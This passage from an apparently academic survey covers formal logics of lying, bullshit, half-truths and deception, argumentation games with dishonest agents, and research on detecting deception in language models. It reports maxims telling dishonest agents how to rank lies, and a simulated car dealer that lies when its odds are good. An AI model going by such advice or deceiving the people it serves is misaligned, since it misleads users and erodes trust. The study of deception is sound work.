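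Around AD 395, Augustine took the more natural view that one should judge a liar by "the sense of his own mind", so a person can lie while saying something true. Replacing knowledge with belief in the formula gives this result. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, quotes the passage in which he says this.

If knowing something means being able to defend it against criticism, as in Caminada's account of the Hortis example, then bullshit comes in degrees. Alex and Bob both say that the bank will fail, but only Bob could defend that claim against Charles, so Alex's statement is closer to bullshit than Bob's. Caminada saw something similar when he and others lobbied government agencies about oil. Officials repeated that proven reserves would last 40 years, but few had heard the objection that oil-exporting countries had inflated their reported reserves in the 1980s,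 when production quotas came to depend on those figures.

This is a useful measure of how well informed a claim is. It is less convincing as a measure of dishonesty, because Alex believes what he says and may care a great deal about getting it right, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth. The officials were following a consensus they could not check, which Caminada himself calls rational.

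### True statements, false conclusions

Suppose Bob wants Alex to think that Hortis is safe. Bob accepts A, that the bank will fail, so he lies if he tells Alex that A should be rejected. He can instead mention that the finance minister promised a rescue on television, and leave out C, that the state lacks the means. Alex is then in Charles's position and has to reject A. To avoid lying, Bob must let Alex draw the conclusion himself. If Bob adds "so the state will save Hortis", he asserts a conclusion that he rejects.

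Caminada calls this kind of half-truth "deception" and points out that it depends on nonmonotonic (or defeasible) reasoning. Classical logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If everything Alex believes is true and he reasons classically, keeping C from him can limit what he works out, but it cannot make him believe anything false. A defeasible reasoner, however, draws conclusions that further information could overturn. Told that Tweety is a bird, most people conclude that Tweety can fly, so a speaker who knows that Tweety is a penguin can deceive them by leaving that out.

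Alex has made no error, since he followed the labelling rules exactly and governments do often keep such promises. Half-truths are hard to guard against because Bob is exploiting a way of reasoning that Alex needs to draw any conclusions from incomplete information.

### Adding belief and intention

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, replace knowledge with belief and add what the speaker is trying to do. Their logic, BIC, has three operators:

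- B_a σ: a believes σ.
- I_a σ: a intends σ.
- C_ab σ: a communicates σ to b.

The operators combine, so I_a B_b σ means that a intends b to believe σ. All three are defined using possible worlds. Agent a believes σ if σ is true in every world compatible with a's beliefs, and intention and communication work the same way, each with its own set of worlds. Under the axioms, no agent believes, intends or communicates a contradiction, and agents are aware of their own beliefs, intentions and communications.

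| Act | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sincere communication | C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ |
| Lie | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ |
| Bullshit | C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ |
| Withholding information | ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ |
| Half-truth on σ, to reach δ | C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b (σ ⊃ δ) |

Pablo now counts as a liar because he believed that Ramon was not at the cemetery. A job applicant withholds information by saying nothing about a criminal record in the hope that the employer will not come to believe there is one.

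In the paper's example of a half-truth, John wants to marry Mary and tells her, truthfully, that he has a permanent position at a company (σ). He expects her to infer that he has a stable income (δ). He knows that the company is almost bankrupt, so he believes that δ is false, but he does not tell her this because he wants her to believe δ.

A speaker may lie without hoping that the hearer will believe the statement. In an example that Sakama and colleagues take from the philosopher James Mahon, a crime boss discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss cannot expect the agent to believe this, but he can hope the agent will think that the boss believes it. To cover such cases, a second definition of lying replaces I_a B_b σ with I_a B_b B_a σ.

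Several results follow from the axioms:

1. *A speaker who communicates σ and intends the hearer to believe it is sincere, lying or bullshitting, and there is no fourth possibility.* The speaker believes σ, believes ¬σ, or believes neither.
2. *Whoever lies about σ also withholds ¬σ.* The liar believes ¬σ. Having communicated σ, the liar cannot also have communicated ¬σ, since nobody communicates a contradiction. And intending the hearer to believe σ implies intending the hearer not to believe ¬σ.
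3. *Nobody can sincerely communicate "σ, but I don't believe σ".* Sincerity would require the speaker to believe σ and also to believe that they do not believe it. Someone who believes σ is aware of believing it, so the speaker would have contradictory beliefs.

The Tweety example shows a weakness in the definition of a half-truth. The definition uses ⊃, the plain "if … then" of classical logic. John believes that his job is permanent and that his income will not be stable, so he must also believe that "if permanent, then stable" is false. The definition therefore applies only when the speaker thinks that the hearer already holds a false belief. Mary may hold one, but Alex had only a sensible rule of thumb.

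A second problem arises if John sincerely adds that the company is nearly bankrupt. Sakama and colleagues write that a half-truth may stop being one when the speaker adds another sincere statement, which is surely right about people. In their logic, however, John's statement remains a half-truth. "If permanent, then stable" entails "if permanent and nearly bankrupt, then stable", and the other conditions are still met as long as John wants Mary to believe the income is stable and does not deny it outright. So John could tell Mary the fact he had been hiding and still count as telling her a half-truth. A defeasible conditional would avoid this, and Caminada's earlier sketch on the argument graph includes one.

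### Maxims for dishonest agents

Sakama and colleagues also advise agents that are going to be dishonest anyway. Three of their maxims concern quantity: lie, bullshit and withhold information only as much as the objective requires. A salesperson who can sell a product by falsely calling it high quality should not falsely call it valuable as well. The larger lie is harder to maintain and makes the customer's beliefs less accurate.

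The other three rank the kinds of dishonesty. An agent should never lie if bullshit would achieve the objective, never lie or bullshit if withholding information would, and never lie, bullshit or withhold if a half-truth would. If agents keep to this order, others who catch one being dishonest can infer what else it might do. A lawyer caught telling a half-truth might still be unwilling to lie, whereas a known liar can be expected to use every other kind of dishonesty too.

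The ranking is open to doubt. Sakama and colleagues put lying below bullshit because a liar deliberately plants a false belief, while a bullshitter does not know whether the statement is false. By that reasoning, half-truths belong near the bottom too, since John deliberately plants a false belief in Mary. They put half-truths at the top because John says only what he believes. But they also prove that every half-truth involves withholding the fact that δ is false, so an agent that follows the last maxim still withholds information, and misleads as well. The order makes much more sense if one cares about what a speaker says than if one cares about what happens to the listener. They do say that the maxims leave open whether a particular act of dishonesty is morally justified.

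### Deception as an effect on the listener

None of the definitions in the table depends on whether the hearer is misled. Sakama and colleagues therefore reserve "deception" for causing another person to have a false belief. In their usage, Bob has told Alex a half-truth, but he has deceived Alex only if Alex changes his mind. Caminada had used the same word for the attempt to mislead.

They sketch the idea with a causal arrow, where p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p. Deception by lying is

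LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ,

so a lies to b about σ, and as a result b believes σ. There are matching formulas for bullshit, withholding and half-truths. The formula does not quite fit their own description, because it does not require σ to be false. If the soldiers believe Pablo, it counts them as deceived, although what they now believe about Ramon is true. Augustine had noticed this too. He held that such a speaker deceives only about what he himself thinks. Adding ¬σ to the formula would repair it.

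Van Ditmarsch and colleagues focus more on the listener, modelling how a lie changes what its audience believes. They agree with Augustine that lying involves an intention to deceive, but leave the intention out of their logic for simplicity. In their basic example, a knows whether p is true, while b and c know only that a knows. When a falsely announces ¬p, a still believes p, but b and c come to believe ¬p and that a believes it too.

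This describes the damage well, including the false belief about the speaker, but it requires very gullible listeners. They accept every announcement, and if one contradicts what they already believe, they end up believing everything. For the bluffing game Liar's Dice, van Ditmarsch and colleagues assume instead that nobody believes any announcement. Most real audiences are somewhere in between.

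### Speakers who see every consequence

Possible-worlds logics have a well-known flaw called *logical omniscience*, which Sakama and colleagues acknowledge. If σ is true in every world compatible with agent a's beliefs, so is everything that follows from σ. Agents therefore believe all the consequences of their beliefs, including every logical truth.

Assuming that agents believe every logical truth seriously weakens a theory of dishonesty, because many deceptions exploit people's failure to see what follows from what. Sakama and colleagues prove that in BIC nobody can lie or bullshit about a logical truth, since everyone already believes it. Yet real advisers regularly bluff about such matters. An adviser who assures a client that a complicated set of contract terms is consistent, without having checked, is bullshitting in the ordinary sense. But if the terms are in fact consistent, their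 consistency is a logical truth, so in BIC the adviser believed it all along and was sincere.

The communication operator has the same property, so anyone who communicates σ also communicates everything that follows from it. If a lender hands over forty pages of terms from which a careful reader could derive a large penalty, the penalty counts as communicated, and the lender cannot have withheld it.

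This problem affects the argument graph less, because the graph lists the arguments that each person has. Charles, for example, lacks C until somebody gives it to him. Using the graph still means assuming that people correctly label the arguments they have, which is reasonable with three arguments but doubtful with 146.

### Belief and intention in a machine

Every definition in the table refers to what the speaker believes, and a program might not meet the belief condition in four of the five. If a program stores its beliefs explicitly, like the agents of Parsons and colleagues, a designer can look them up, but the design of the store still matters. Icard and colleagues use a store that treats anything it does not support as false. They note that it cannot represent a speaker who believes neither σ nor ¬σ, and so cannot represent bullshit. It classes such a speaker as dishonest, along with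 liars.

Language models have no such store, so researchers have to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour or internal activity. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether inferred beliefs help to predict what a model will do. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked a model 16 questions, some about how probable something was and others about what to do, including whether to take a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers by a single number, the model's degree of belief.

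This worked well for highly capable models. An estimate from one group of answers put the others in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method worked much less well for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception means *knowingly* misleading someone, so the term is useful only for systems whose behaviour we can predict from their beliefs in this way.

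Their results also complicate the question of whose beliefs these are. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each run. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the runs. The same sentence from the same model might therefore be a lie in one conversation and sincere in another.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of 12 models to sort statements into true, false and neither. These categories correspond to the sincere speaker, the liar and the bullshitter. They then checked how often a belief survived when the model considered it together with other statements that it did not reject. For a typical model, beliefs about which country a city is in survived on average in about 88% of such pairings,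 and beliefs about what a drug treats in about 71%. The probabilities were rarely exactly consistent with each other, though small corrections usually made them so. BIC requires exact consistency, so it describes both these models and people only approximately.

Intention may be harder to establish than belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is hard to establish even when the output is plainly false. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play makes its owner think it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a view of what the opponent will think. Telling the two apart requires varying what the audience believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

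Role-play also makes it difficult to tell whether a model is lying. In one test, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent and has the President ask whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, including a description of its own unflinching gaze, and an author who writes a lying character is not lying. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they thought it had probably come to believe it. If so, its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake rather than a lie.

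A simpler target would be any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever it intends. Smith and colleagues find that this removes the question of intention but leaves the questions about belief.

Asking a model about the rules of assertion does not show whether its own assertions express beliefs either, since a model can give the right answers even if its assertions do not. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which nobody can sincerely communicate in BIC. The models mostly identified that something was wrong. They were also far more likely to accept the sentence when the speaker was only reading it from a worksheet, by 53 percentage points on average when they reasoned first. But when Zheng and colleagues asked what a speaker could say in a given state of mind, and separately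 what state of mind a remark revealed, the answers were inconsistent, and the models seemed to be recalling a known paradox.

### Definitions that need no beliefs

Strictly speaking, BIC does not apply to a system with no settled beliefs, since every agent in BIC believes at least the logical truths. If its definitions were applied anyway, such a system could not lie, withhold information, tell a half-truth or be sincere, because each of these requires the speaker to believe something. Everything it said would fit the formula for bullshit, even if it were true, because that formula requires only the absence of belief.

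*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. This definition also can't apply to a model that has no beliefs.

The concept of bullshit is more useful if we define it by how a system produces its statements. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy, produces bullshit, even without a bullshitter. The tuition fee chatbot, whose reward had no term for truth, is a clear case. This definition identifies a fault in the design, but it doesn't help us judge individual statements. Ruth's chatbot would be bullshitting even when it recommended the eating course and mentioned the waiting list, if that happened to score best.

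Some definitions of deception are still based on its effects. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines a system as deceptive, whatever its intentions, if its signals lead someone to form a false belief and to act in a way that benefits the system. This can be tested without examining the system's internals, but it includes some innocent errors and excludes some failed attempts. If the clinic's records wrongly show a free place on the course and Ruth signs up, the system counts as deceptive because it gained from her false belief, even though it only passed on a mistake. If it hides the waiting list but she already knows about it, it does not count as deceptive.

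Caminada's treatment of Bob suggests a way to avoid both problems, at least for programs that work from a graph of arguments. We can compare the arguments the program holds with those it passed on. The program told a half-truth if the full set leads to one verdict, the selection leads the listener to another, and the program made the selection because it would have that effect. Ruth's chatbot told a half-truth if its graph contains the waiting list and it left the list out to keep her predicted belief high. The clinic's mistake does not qualify, because the program held nothing back. In place of belief, the test uses the program's list of arguments, which anyone with access can read, and in place of intention it uses the rule by which the program selects its moves.

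A language model has no such list. As a substitute, a tester can give the model a fixed set of documents and compare them with its statements to the user. But the model also draws on what it learned in training, and for that part the tester still has to estimate what the model believes.

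## How agents deceive and suspect each other in a dialogue

When Bob told Alex only about the minister's promise, Alex had no chance to answer. In a dialogue, Alex could have asked whether Bob was keeping something back, and Bob would have needed a reply, perhaps a second half-truth to protect the first. Several researchers have modelled such exchanges by giving each agent a private set of arguments and letting it make claims that those arguments do not support.

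### A dishonest prosecutor

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) describes a game in which two players take turns. Each begins with its own argumentation framework and adds to it whatever the other player puts forward. A player may use false or inaccurate arguments to win.

*Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) then builds the players' arguments from explicit facts and rules, some of which have exceptions. In this version, each reply must defeat the argument it answers. In one example, a prosecutor argues that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive, and the defence replies that there is no evidence. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness who saw the suspect on the night of the crime. The defence objects that it was too dark for the testimony to be credible. An honest prosecutor has no reply and loses. A dishonest one says that it was not dark, because the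 witness saw the suspect by the light of the victim's apartment. His rule is that it is not dark if there is a light, unless the light is broken, and he knows that this light was broken.

Sakama sorts claims into five grades by how well the speaker's own beliefs support them. The last column of the table gives invented variations on the claim about the light.

| Grade | The speaker's own beliefs | What the prosecutor believes when he says the light made it bright enough |
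|---|---|---|
| Credible | support the conclusion for the reason given | the light was working |
| Misleading | support the conclusion, but for another reason | the light was broken, but there was a full moon |
| Incredible | support the conclusion on one reasonable view and not on another | two reports about the light conflict, and neither is better |
| Incorrect | do not support the conclusion, but are consistent with it | the light was broken, and he knows nothing else about how dark it was |
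| False | contradict the conclusion | it was dark |

By these definitions, the claim in Sakama's own example is incorrect rather than false. A player who cannot make a credible claim should prefer an incredible one, then an incorrect one, then a false one. Misleading claims are pointless because the player could reach the same conclusion honestly.

Sakama proves that if neither player's rules have exceptions, every claim in the game is credible, because players can use only facts and rules that they already hold or have heard from the other side. To be dishonest, they have to ignore an exception, as the prosecutor ignored the broken light. The game therefore models selective reasoning well, but it can't represent invention, such as a prosecutor making up a second eyewitness. Sakama also proves that an honest player who believes everything the opponent believes, and more, always wins. Such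 a player doesn't need to be dishonest, so the players with a reason to be are those who lack some of what their opponents know.

Sakama's 2012 paper also discusses how a player can detect the other's dishonest arguments. Any opponent could look for conflicts with the other's earlier statements. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019) describes a similar check, in which the listener compares the speaker's public claims with what the listener believes the speaker accepts.

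A speaker caught in a contradiction can claim to have changed their mind. For example, someone may argue one day that Nixon was a pacifist and the next day that he was not. They can then say that the two arguments attack each other, so either position is reasonable, and that they have moved from one to the other. The 2019 paper observes that a false claim of this kind can be hard to tell from an innocent change of mind.

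### Each agent's picture of the other

In *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, Takahashi and Yokohama point out that Sakama's game has no moves for accusing the other player of dishonesty or for answering such an accusation. Their model adds both and focuses on hiding arguments, the kind of dishonesty that Caminada called deception.

In their example, a student called Alice wants another student, Bob, to apply to the same laboratory as her. Each of them has two argumentation frameworks:

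- Alice has her own framework, AF_A, and a prediction of Bob's, PAF_B.
- Bob has his own framework, AF_B, and a prediction of Alice's, PAF_A.

The model assumes that Bob's prediction of Alice's framework, PAF_A, is a subset of both her actual framework and his own (PAF_A ⊆ AF_A and PAF_A ⊆ AF_B). Bob may therefore overlook some of what Alice knows, but he never attributes to her an argument that she lacks, or one that he lacks himself, since he builds his prediction from his own knowledge. The same assumptions hold for Alice's prediction of Bob.

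The dialogue opens with Alice asserting the claim she wants Bob to accept. After that there are three kinds of move:

- *Assert*: give a new argument against something the other has said.
- *Suspect*: accuse the other of hiding a particular objection to what they said. The objection must appear in the accuser's prediction of the other's framework, and the labelling of that prediction must not reject it.
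- *Excuse*: answer a suspicion immediately, with an argument that attacks the objection. An excuse may not belong to a circle of attacks that runs through the objection.

When an agent could either suspect or assert, it suspects. Each argument an agent utters is added to the listener's framework and to both predictions, and the agents then recompute the grounded labelling.

Let L(F, R) be the label of argument R in framework F. If Alice puts forward R, then

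- R is *dishonest* if L(AF_A, R) is not "accepted", and
- R is *suspicious* to Bob if L(PAF_A, R) is not "accepted".

Honesty depends on what Alice actually accepts, whereas suspicion depends on what Bob thinks she accepts. An argument Alice is undecided about also counts as dishonest, so the definition covers some bullshit as well as the hiding of arguments.

A dialogue ends when Bob suspects Alice and she cannot excuse herself, in which case she counts as dishonest. It also ends when neither of them has anything left to assert or suspect. Alice has then persuaded Bob if his own framework accepts her opening claim.

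### The strict professor

Alice likes strict professors and Bob likes generous ones. Professor Charlie is both strict and generous, and Alice knows what Bob prefers. The arguments are:

- A: They should apply to Charlie's laboratory, because he is generous.
- B: Charlie is strict, and Bob does not like strict professors.
- C: Charlie is not strict, because he gave Alice an excellent grade for a report that was not very good.
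- C′: They should apply although Charlie is strict, because he can help Bob's promotion.
- D: Some of Charlie's students failed.

Alice has five arguments, A, B, C, C′ and D. B attacks A, both C and C′ attack B, and D attacks C. She accepts D, so she rejects C. She accepts C′, so she rejects B and accepts A. Bob's prediction of her arguments includes A, B and D but not C′.

In the first scenario, Alice asserts A. Bob suspects her of hiding B because, as far as he can tell, she has no answer to it. She offers C as an excuse, which is dishonest because she knows about the failed students. Bob believes she knows about them, so he suspects her again. She must now answer D immediately, but she can't, because C′ would have answered B but doesn't answer D. The dialogue ends with Alice exposed.

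The second scenario starts the same way, except that Alice uses C′ as her excuse. Bob adds it to his model of her, and the new labelling accepts A, so he no longer suspects her. If he has no objections of his own, she has persuaded him.

For the third scenario, Takahashi and Yokohama add two arguments to Alice's framework. She answers D with E, that the failures are just a rumour because the notice board showed that everyone passed. She keeps F, an objection to E, to herself. The paper does not specify F, but it might be that the board listed only the students who passed. Bob's prediction does not include F.

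| Argument | Alice's own label | Bob's prediction after A | After excuse C | After excuse E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepted | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| B | rejected | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| C | rejected | absent | rejected | accepted |
| D | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| E | rejected | absent | absent | accepted |
| F | accepted | absent | absent | absent |

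Alice has now told Bob two things that she rejects, and his picture of her accepts both. The second dishonest excuse repaired the first.

A is honest in all three scenarios, even though Alice doesn't mention Charlie's strictness when she says it. An argument counts as honest if the speaker accepts it after considering everything she knows, and Alice accepts A because C′ outweighs B in her framework. That verdict is fair if Bob would also accept C′ as a reason. It is less convincing if his promotion matters to Alice but not to him, because she has then hidden the one fact that would have decided the question for him.

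### The limits of suspicion

Bob can only suspect Alice of hiding an argument that he already has, because his prediction of her is part of his own framework. He could never have suspected her of hiding F, and he suspected her of hiding B only because he knew about Charlie's reputation. To suspect her of hiding an argument, he must also think that she knows it. This defence therefore doesn't protect people who lack the missing fact, although half-truths harm them most.

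The rule about excuses could also condemn an honest speaker, because Takahashi and Yokohama count any agent without an excuse as dishonest, whether or not she has been. They offer a proof that an honest speaker always has an excuse. If Alice accepts A, and Bob suspects her of hiding B, then B is in her framework as well. She can only accept A if she rejects B, which requires her to accept an argument that attacks B, and she can give that argument as her excuse.

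The proof does not account for the ban on circular excuses. Suppose Alice's only answer to B is an argument G, H attacks G, and B attacks H. The attacks form a circle (G → B → H → G), so under the ban she cannot use G, even if she has a conclusive answer to H and is right to accept G.

Bob may also credit Alice with knowledge she does not have, a mistake people often make when they accuse each other of bad faith. Suppose Alice has never heard about the failed students and sincerely believes that Charlie is lenient. Bob assumes she has heard and accuses her of hiding it. She has no reply, so she counts as dishonest when she is only uninformed. The model excludes this case by assuming that agents never overestimate what others know. Takahashi and Yokohama say that researchers should also study models without that assumption.

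They also give a condition under which a suspicious argument is sure to be cleared if the speaker chooses her moves well. Roughly, she needs a line of argument that answers every objection the listener can raise based on his picture of her. She need not accept the answers herself. A dishonest speaker with a large enough stock of arguments may therefore escape detection, so an exchange of suspicions and excuses tests the size of her stock at least as much as her honesty.

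This is still a dialectical model in form, with a protocol, attacks and a labelling. But the "suspect" move requires a listener model, which previous sections described as a rhetorical tool for choosing arguments. Here the listener also models the speaker. Bob needs this model because hiding an argument looks the same in a transcript as not having one. The drawback is that the protocol lacks what Prakken calls a public semantics. Someone reading the transcript can see that Bob accused Alice of hiding B, but cannot check whether his model of her justified the accusation.

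### Simulating dishonest dialogues

In *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* (2018), Kokusho and Takahashi tested how much a persuader gains from dishonesty in this model. They made five trees of attacking arguments, each with fewer than 20, and gave one agent the whole tree and the other about half. One agent had a prediction of the other, whose own prediction started empty. This gave four types of starting position, with 50 cases of each.

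A program ran every possible dialogue for each case. A persuader won by getting the listener to accept the opening claim or by exposing the listener as dishonest. Kokusho and Takahashi called the persuader dominant in a case if she won at least as many dialogues as she lost. In the results below, the listener could be dishonest, and either agent could pass at any time.

| Who has the whole tree | Who starts with a prediction | Honest persuader dominant | Dishonest persuader dominant |
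|---|---|---|---|
| persuader | persuader | 32% | 36% |
| listener | listener | 40% | 40% |
| persuader | listener | 60% | 62% |
| listener | persuader | 40% | 40% |

Allowing the persuader to be dishonest changed the result in three of 200 cases and never made her lose her dominance. Part of her gain was unexpected: dishonest arguments gave her more to say, and so more chances to catch the listener being dishonest. In one case, an honest persuader lost every dialogue, while a dishonest one won 22 of them, or 2%, by exposing the listener's dishonesty.

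Changing the rule about passing had larger effects. When Kokusho and Takahashi let agents pass only if they had no other move, and allowed both agents to be dishonest, the persuader's share of dominant cases fell from 62% to 50% in the third type and rose from 40% to 64% in the fourth.

The researchers hoped to find a relation between the agents' initial arguments and the outcome, but found none. Persuaders with a prediction of the listener did worse than those without, at 36% against 62%. The researchers had expected the opposite, and attributed the difference to the listeners' particular frameworks. The comparison is also confounded, because the listener had a prediction in the second group but not in the first.

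These small numbers are weak evidence that dishonesty does not help the persuader, because the program counted every legal dialogue equally, including those in which the persuader chose a foolish lie. A skilled deceiver would look for the few dialogues in which dishonesty works, as Alice did in the third scenario. Kokusho and Takahashi call their results preliminary and name the strategic choice of moves as the next topic to study.

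One of their findings does favour the listener, which can expose a deceiver even if it starts with no prediction, because it adds every argument spoken during the dialogue to its prediction. The listener therefore has some reason to keep a deceiver talking.

### Deceiving someone takes a theory of their mind

In these games an agent can be dishonest without thinking about what the listener will conclude, but Ştefan Sarkadi argues that real deception requires such thinking. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), he defines deception as intending to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to reach some further goal. An agent can only form this intention if it can work out what the other will infer, which requires a *theory of mind*, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires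 and intentions to others. He adds that the reasoning has to be defeasible, because a deceiver's conclusions about another mind are guesses that new information can overturn.

On this view, the programs that generated fake news and deepfakes at the time were only tools of human deceivers, because they could not work out what to tell whom. That is less clearly true of newer language models that write down a guess at the other person's beliefs before they respond.

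Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the idea into a working program. Donald is a car dealer who wants to sell a BMW that he believes is unsafe. Ivan, a possible buyer, asks whether it is safe. Donald believes that Ivan follows the rule "if a car is safe, buy it". He chooses his answer in four steps:

1. He imagines saying that the car is not safe. Ivan would believe him, and Donald can find no way for Ivan to conclude from this that he should buy. He therefore assumes that Ivan will not.
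2. He imagines saying that the car is safe. Ivan would believe this, apply his rule and conclude that he should buy, which is what Donald wants.
3. He estimates the chance that the deception will succeed as θ = α × β × γ. Here α is Ivan's trust in him, β is his skill at reading that trust, and γ is his confidence in his model of Ivan.
4. If θ reaches his threshold, he lies. Otherwise he tells the truth. The threshold is 0.25 for a *reckless* deceiver and 0.75 for a *cautious* one.

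The reasoning is defeasible at its first step, where Donald treats his failure to derive the conclusion as proof that it cannot be derived. He would be wrong if Ivan had some other reason to buy.

Ivan also has a threshold, which is 0.25 when he is *credulous* and 0.75 when he is *sceptical*. He believes an answer if his trust is at least that high, and otherwise he believes the opposite of what he hears. The table shows what happens to a sceptical Ivan when β and γ are both 0.8.

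| Ivan's trust | Donald | θ | Donald's answer | What Ivan comes to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | reckless | 0.51 | safe | it is safe, so he should buy |
| 0.8 | cautious | 0.51 | not safe | it is not safe |
| 0.4 | reckless | 0.26 | safe | it is not safe |
| 0.4 | cautious | 0.26 | not safe | it is safe, so he should buy |

In the last row, Donald gives up trying to deceive Ivan and tells him the truth, but Ivan still ends up with the false belief that Donald had wanted him to have. Sarkadi and colleagues call this *unintended deception* and treat it as their most significant result. They conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic and give a deceiver what he wants without effort.

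This result depends on Ivan inferring that the opposite of the dealer's answer is true, which is an odd kind of scepticism. Most people who distrust a car dealer don't do this, and they would be especially unlikely to when he has just advised them against his own car. They stay undecided or ask a mechanic. If Ivan had done that, he would not have been fooled in the last row, so the result is better read as a warning against treating a distrusted source as reliably wrong.

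The model of Donald also has a gap. In the last row, he estimates Ivan's trust at a level that makes disbelief likely, but still simulates an Ivan who believes whatever he hears. If he had used the estimate in the simulation, he might have chosen to deceive Ivan by telling the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues recognise that this double bluff needs a higher level of theory of mind than they gave Donald. They also set the three numbers by hand and leave methods of estimating them to others.

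Ivan's trust is a crude form of what rhetoricians call *ethos*, a speaker's perceived character and credibility. Dung's framework does not represent the speaker, but in this model the same words from Donald lead to opposite conclusions depending on how much Ivan trusts him.

Neither agent has a way to question the other's story. Another of Sarkadi's models, which he describes in the handbook chapter, partly addresses this by adding an interrogation. The deceiver tries to get a story accepted, and each side uses a model of the other to build arguments. The model covers detecting deception, but he had not turned it into a program.

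*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulates societies of agents that deceive and investigate each other using different levels of theory of mind. At the first level, an agent reasons about what another agent believes, and at the second, it reasons about what the other agent thinks it believes. In the simulations, investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which set off an arms race between the two groups.

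The strict professor example shows why an extra level of modelling would help. Alice's excuse about the notice board worked because Bob did not think she knew of any objection to it. She could not have been sure of that in advance, because she models the arguments Bob has but not his model of her. If she modelled that too, she could restrict herself to excuses he would never suspect. Bob would then have to work out which excuses she expected him to believe.

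## Whether the rules of argument can make honesty pay

Alice's second dishonest excuse worked because Bob had no way to suspect the objection she was hiding. Listeners who have to detect hidden arguments will often be in the same position. The alternative is to design the rules of debate so that speakers gain nothing by hiding arguments, which makes detection unnecessary. If such rules exist, they are the dialectical side's best answer to dishonesty.

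Economists call this kind of work *mechanism design*. The designer wants an outcome that depends on information only the participants have, and participants will misreport it if that helps them. Auctions are the standard example. If the winner pays her own bid, a bidder who values a vase at £100 has a reason to bid less. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding £80 would not lower her price if she won, and she would lose the vase if someone else bid £90. Bidding £120 would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between £100 and £120, and she would then pay more than the vase is worth to her. Bidding £100 is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. Rules are strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone.

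### Disclosing arguments to a judge

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, treated a debate in the same way. Each participant's private information is the set of arguments they can put forward. All participants disclose arguments at the same time, and a judge combines these into one graph and applies the grounded labelling. The designer wants the verdict the judge would reach with everyone's arguments, so honesty means disclosing everything.

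Participants could cheat by inventing arguments or by hiding them. Rahwan and Larson rule out invention by assuming an outside verifier who can tell whether a participant could really make an argument, and who expels anyone caught making one up. They compare this to a court that discredits a witness for perjury. They concentrate on hiding because it is almost impossible to detect.

In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study simultaneous disclosure because of a standard result called the *revelation principle*, which states that if any procedure can achieve an outcome, so can one in which the participants report what they know and have no reason to lie. They note that the principle can fail when the facts restrict what each party can say. In some debates, a more elaborate procedure may therefore do better.

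In 2009, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, gave each participant a *focal argument*, the only one whose acceptance matters to them. They showed that hiding can pay in a chain of just four arguments. Here is an invented dispute with the same graph:

- A (Paul): The car is safe, because it passed an inspection last month.
- B (Olga): The inspection proves little, because regulators fined the garage for passing faulty cars.
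- C (the garage's owner): The fine means nothing, because a court overturned it.
- D (Paul): A higher court has since restored the fine.

The attacks run D → C → B → A. Paul's focal argument is A, and the other two have only one argument each.

| | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone discloses everything | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Paul hides D | not disclosed | accepted | rejected | accepted |

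Olga and the garage's owner cannot gain by staying silent, but Paul wins only if he hides D. The grounded labelling is therefore not strategy-proof in general.

### When disclosure is the best strategy

Rahwan and colleagues also found the exact condition under which it is. Write Hᵢ for the arguments that participant i holds, fᵢ for i's focal argument, O for whatever the others disclose, and GE(X) for the arguments that the grounded labelling accepts in the graph made from X. The rules are strategy-proof if and only if, for every participant i, every set S ⊆ Hᵢ and every O,

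fᵢ ∉ GE(Hᵢ ∪ O) implies fᵢ ∉ GE((Hᵢ \ S) ∪ O).

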